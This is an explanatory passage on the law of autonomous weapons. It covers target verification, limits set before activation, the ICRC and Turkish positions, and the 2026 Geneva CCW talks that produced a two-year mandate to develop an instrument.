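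No rule sets a minimum time for checking a target. What is feasible depends on the situation, so a ship's captain with 15 seconds may lawfully check less than a targeting officer with a week. Who set the deadline therefore also matters legally. An officer who could have waited a day for a new photograph has a much weaker claim that checking was not feasible. The same applies to a headquarters that assigns its officers more targets each day than they can verify, although courts have rarely had to decide how far overwork excuses anyone.

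### Whether limits set in advance can satisfy the law

Pre-set limits require operators to make these judgements earlier. Suppose an officer activates a weapon at eight in the morning to attack military trucks on a road. She knows that the market beside the road is closed, and sets the weapon to work for two hours. If the market opens at nine, an attack that would have been lawful at eight may no longer be lawful. She can stop the weapon if she has a working data link; otherwise, she should have limited it to an hour. If the market has no regular hours, a time limit won't solve the problem.

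Supporters of pre-set limits can point out that people have always made such judgements early. A gunner, for example, cannot call back a shell, but it usually lands within a minute or two, near a place that somebody chose. A weapon that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours leaves far more time for the facts to change. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where.

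The Turkish government has made the clearest case for early decisions. In an automatic United Nations transcript of talks in Geneva in September 2026, its delegate argues that human control need not be constant or direct at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey would also allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised. This position is hard to dispute for a ship under missile attack, but it is much less convincing for a weapon that searches a town for people to attack, because limits on area and time do not distinguish people who are surrendering or carrying a wounded neighbour.

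The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank or an incoming missile is military by nature, while a bridge or a house becomes a military objective only because of its location or use. A sensor may recognise a tank, but it usually cannot detect whether soldiers are still using a house.

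That distinction matches the practical difference between the ship, whose sensors can measure what its limits depend on, and the targeting headquarters. The Red Cross's rule would still not catch every mistake. It would not have protected the friendly American jet that the *Gettysburg* shot down, because the jet was a military aircraft by nature.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed extra rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 conference. The United States instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won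 little support.

A group of government experts then spent three years working on what an agreement could contain. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, its chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister counted 128 states in that consensus and that the text was not yet public.

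#### Human control in the experts' text

An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts may have changed this phrase before September, so it may not be the agreed wording. Turkey's statement on the final text confirms that the text refers to both control and human judgement. Turkey joined on the understanding that these references create no new legal standard, so the agreement may have little binding force.

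Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the experts had decided which weapons to cover by looking at what a weapon can do rather than its intended purpose. A weapon that attacks a particular formation its users have identified differs from one that picks its own targets within a category. The US directive makes almost the same distinction, between a column of tanks and a type of tank. Governments that disagree about a treaty therefore seem to agree fairly well on what it would cover.

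Campaigners want "meaningful human control", and they think the US requirement of "appropriate" judgement falls well short of that. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect the weapon after activating it, whereas a commander can exercise judgement entirely beforehand. But "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate". An operator with a stop button and two seconds to press it could satisfy a loose definition of either. A useful rule would have to specify what the operator must be able to learn and change, and by when.

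#### A mandate to develop, not to negotiate

According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, were ready to negotiate on the experts' text by August 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its allies wanted the next conference to allow a year for negotiating a binding protocol. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed binding negotiations.

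The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The article also cites a Swiss broadcaster's report that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. This account of their November positions is secondhand, but it is consistent with what both did in 2021. Turkey has stated its opposition to a binding treaty directly.

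The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A News reports that the Red Cross pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

The new mandate does not change what an operator may do. A captain who orders a weapon to fire automatically and a targeting officer who approves a strike have the same legal duties as before the conference. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might change little for the officer, because a person who selects each target from a list generated by software is not using an autonomous weapon.

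Treaty supporters could also negotiate their own agreement outside the convention, where no single state could block it, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and an agreement without them would not directly limit three of the countries with the most money to spend on autonomous weapons. It might still influence them if their allies refused to host or buy weapons that broke its rules.
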